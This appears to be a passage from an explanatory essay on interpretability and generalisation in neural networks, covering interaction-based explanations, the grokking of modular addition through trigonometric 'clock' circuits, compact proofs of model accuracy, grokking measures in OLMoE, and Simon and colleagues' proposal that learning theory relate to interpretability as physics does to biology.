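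The baseline method also needs labelled test data, and anyone who has that data can measure the error directly. The interactions can show where a gap arises, but they cannot predict it. *Technical Report* calls the learning of non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap. This is partly true by definition, because the interactions' effects add up to the network's output, so every mistake must appear in some of them. An interaction might also be missing from the baseline only because the two networks started from different random weights. Comparing two networks trained on the same half of the data would show how often that happens.

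### What the interactions depend on

The effects depend on what replaces a masked part. Suppose a different replacement for "not" changes the output for "bad" alone from −2.0 to −1.0. The joint effect then falls from 2.7 to 1.7, although the effects still add up to 0.8. Both descriptions fit the network exactly, and the sum rule gives no reason to prefer either.

The group's replacements include the average colour of all pixels, a special token for missing words, and a fixed list of activations in an early layer. None of these clearly means "nothing is here", since a network can also respond to a grey square, for example. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) warns that some models may have no input value that represents the absence of a feature, in which case interactions of this kind may not be suitable explanations.

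The number of subsets is a more practical limit. A photograph divided into a 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵ masked versions, or about 34 million, which Zhang, Ren and Lou consider too many to run. In their main experiments, they masked only combinations of the ten blocks with the highest average activation and left the other 15 visible. For text, they picked ten words or phrases by hand. The R² of 0.997 therefore measures only how well the interactions explain the influence of the ten chosen parts while the rest of the input stays fixed.

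Whether a person recognises an interaction as a concept depends mostly on its parts. The words "not" and "bad" are already meaningful, so their joint effect is easy to interpret. A joint effect of blocks 3, 7 and 12 of a photograph shows that the network uses these blocks together, but not whether it responds to their colour, their texture or an edge running through them. In one experiment, researchers had people mark the eyes, nose and other parts in 50 pictures of faces with glasses, so the labels were easy to read. A list of 100 common interactions then covered 83% of the noticeable ones in each picture.

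Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing inside the network that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. An interaction describes how the output depends on parts of the input and does not identify a vehicle. Zhang, Ren and Lou write that the whole network encodes each interaction, and they see this as an advantage because interactions carry over between networks more readily than individual units do. They also concede that the phrases their method finds may differ from human intuition and that other decompositions are possible. Interactions thus connect reading and measurement, but they do so by describing the network from outside, much as Ashby's experimenter would.

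### A network that learned to add on a clock

The clearest case of a measurement that came from studying a network's internals concerns grokking, or delayed generalisation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums for training. The network soon got all of the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the other sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

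The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as angles, as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 is a turn of 270 degrees followed by one of 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network uses several such clocks at once. On clock k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with rules from school trigonometry, such as

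cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

over five clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

With only one clock, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On clock 14, moving forward by 8 numbers is almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other clocks separate the two. With all the clocks weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

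Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one clock. Replacing those units' activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five clocks from the outputs raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five clocks lowered it by 70%.

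They could then define two measures for any point in training. The restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the five clocks, and it shows how well the clocks work alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data without the clocks, and it shows how well the network can do by memorising.

| Epochs | Phase | What the measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The excluded loss falls with the training loss, so the network is not yet using the clocks |
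| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The test loss suddenly drops as the network loses what it memorised |

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built its clocks. Weight decay appears to drive the change, because the clocks solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers also used the idea that grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one to predict new effects, which they then confirmed. In one of these, called ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on less data.

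Interactions between input parts would probably reveal little of this. The network's input is two numbers and an equals sign, and neither number is useful without the other. For a sum in the training data, a network that had memorised the answer and one that had calculated it could both show one large joint effect of the two numbers, so researchers had to look inside the network to tell them apart.

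### From a reading to a guarantee

Someone who has checked that the network adds numbers as if on clock faces has good reason to expect it to get nearly all 12,769 sums right, including those it never trained on. Understanding how this network works also explains most of why it generalises, because the task defines every possible input and every right answer. Nobody has a comparable list of the photographs a bird classifier will be given, so explaining how it generalises requires knowledge of birds and photographers as well as of its features.

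In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a reading of this kind to write proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copying what they attend to. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Proofs that use the mechanism are much shorter.

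| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the network's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, so the lower guarantees reflect what the shorter proofs leave unexplained. A proof must allow for the worst case in every part of the network it does not describe. If 100 small unexplained terms each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. One cruder way of handling these terms guaranteed only about 0.0003% accuracy, when guessing would get 1.6%. Gross and colleagues identify such accumulating errors as a key obstacle. For large models, whose readings leave much more unexplained, the guarantees could easily become vacuous,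 like the capacity bounds.

Formal checks of features in language models have had modest results so far. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the 20 strongest features in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 and could guarantee for only two or three that they would remain among the strongest when the text was reworded.

### Whether this carries over to large models

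Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their two measures apply only to small networks doing one particular task. The measures show that a change is under way, but not when the test loss will drop. They also depend on knowing which five clocks the finished network uses, so nobody could have computed them during the first training run. Three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical, since researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and apply them to earlier points in training. It still names grokking as the setting where the approach has worked most completely.

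Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Large models usually see each text only about once in training, so the researchers adapted the definition and checked whether accuracy on benchmark questions rose only after the loss on related groups of training texts had stopped falling. It did, but at different times for different groups, rather than in a single jump as in modular addition. The delay was longer for groups that the model took longer to learn.

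In OLMoE, a router in each layer sends each token to a few of the layer's many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers recorded the sequence of experts used for each text and counted the edits needed to turn one text's sequence into another's. They also measured how smoothly the choice of experts changed from layer to layer. After the model had learned a group of texts, their sequences were more alike and the choice of experts changed more smoothly between layers. Across four subject areas, these measures correlated with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently.

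These measures can be calculated from the inside of the network without knowing what any expert does. They take little compute and need no test data, which makes them more useful to an engineer than a measure that requires a complete interpretation of the network. But Li and colleagues sampled only ten points from one training run and calculated the correlations after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any quantity that also changed steadily over that period would have correlated strongly with accuracy, so the measures still need to be tested on other models.

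A reading may be most useful when new data come from a different source, a case that neither a test set nor most bounds cover. Someone who knows that the tomato classifier relies on redness, and that Farm B grows yellow tomatoes, can predict its mistakes there without testing it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) similarly predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct by checking internal variables that causally affect those answers. On unfamiliar kinds of input, these predictions were better than ones based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

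*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that internal patterns on familiar data can indicate which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar data. But in one task, the patterns predicted the rule even when the model did not rely on them to carry it out. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose an illness from a rash that does not cause it. Good predictions alone therefore do not show that researchers understand a mechanism, and researchers who only want predictions may not need to.

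### Calculating the error when there is nothing to read

For very wide networks in the lazy limit, theorists can calculate the error on new data from the neural tangent kernel without interpreting the hidden features. A dictionary of those features would be useless, because they are still the arbitrary mixtures of pixels that the network started with.

This settles the question in principle, but it is weak evidence about ordinary networks because the calculation depends on leaving out feature learning. A theory of their errors will probably have to specify which features training produces. It could describe those features purely mathematically, for example by their directions and strengths, without mentioning beaks or reeds. Li and colleagues run into this difficulty because the theorem supporting their measures assumes the lazy limit, whereas they observed OLMoE reorganising itself.

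Simon and colleagues describe the same gap in the theory. Theorists can solve deep linear networks, whose weights change in complicated ways but whose outputs are simple functions of the input, and kernel methods, which learn complicated functions but keep their features fixed. Apart from a few special cases, they have no solvable model that both changes its weights in complicated ways and learns complicated functions, as every practical network does.

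### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues propose that the theory of learning should be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. Both fields study the same networks, but at different levels. A theory of learning would be quantitative, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Interpretability deals with meaning, which is hard to express mathematically. For example, it is hard to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, which they say is why people invented deep learning.

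They think theory could help interpretability by testing its assumptions. Researchers who search for features usually assume that features are directions, that a feature or circuit sits in a limited part of the network, that only a few features matter for each input, and that complex calculations consist of simpler ones. With a theory, researchers could derive the conditions under which each assumption holds. For example, they would know before training a sparse autoencoder on a layer whether to expect a sparse set of directions there.

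Theory could also explain why a mechanism exists. Simon and colleagues compare this to the way evolution explains how organs came to have the forms that anatomists describe. Interpretability researchers mostly study finished networks, with exceptions such as Nanda and colleagues' work on phases of training.

In return, interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain in networks that handle realistic data. The clocks are an example. After researchers found that networks solve arithmetic tasks with sines and cosines, several groups of theorists set out to explain why training leads to such features. Without that finding, theorists might not have thought to look for them.

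Simon and colleagues also respond to several doubts about whether the theory is possible or worth having. One is that capable people have tried for decades without success. They reply that the success of deep learning is recent, that experiments now take little time or money, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Another is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a language model. They accept this, but point to partial theories that engineers already use, such as the rules for carrying learning rates over to larger models. A third is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply in part that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. A formula that an AI system discovered and nobody understood would be another black box, even if it gave the right error rate.

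Another objection is that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture a model's behaviour, such as its goals and personality, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues add a third level for behaviour, which they compare to psychology, and expect interpretability to connect it with the theory of learning. They also respond to critics who say the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, arguing that it needs both. The features a bird classifier learns depend on what photographs of birds have in common, and the equations for gradient descent don't contain that information.

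The comparison with physics and biology also gives some reason for caution. Physics has given biologists microscopes and X-ray images, but nobody worked out what the liver does from the laws of motion. If the analogy holds, a successful theory of learning would make networks easier to study, but people would still have to find out what the features mean in each network separately.

The two fields also lack a shared definition of a feature. Theorists look for hidden activations that change during training, while interpretability researchers look for something that corresponds to a property of the input. Hidden activations could change during training without the network containing anything that a person could name. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among their open problems. Until researchers agree on one, a theorem about feature learning may not apply to the features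 that interpretability researchers label.
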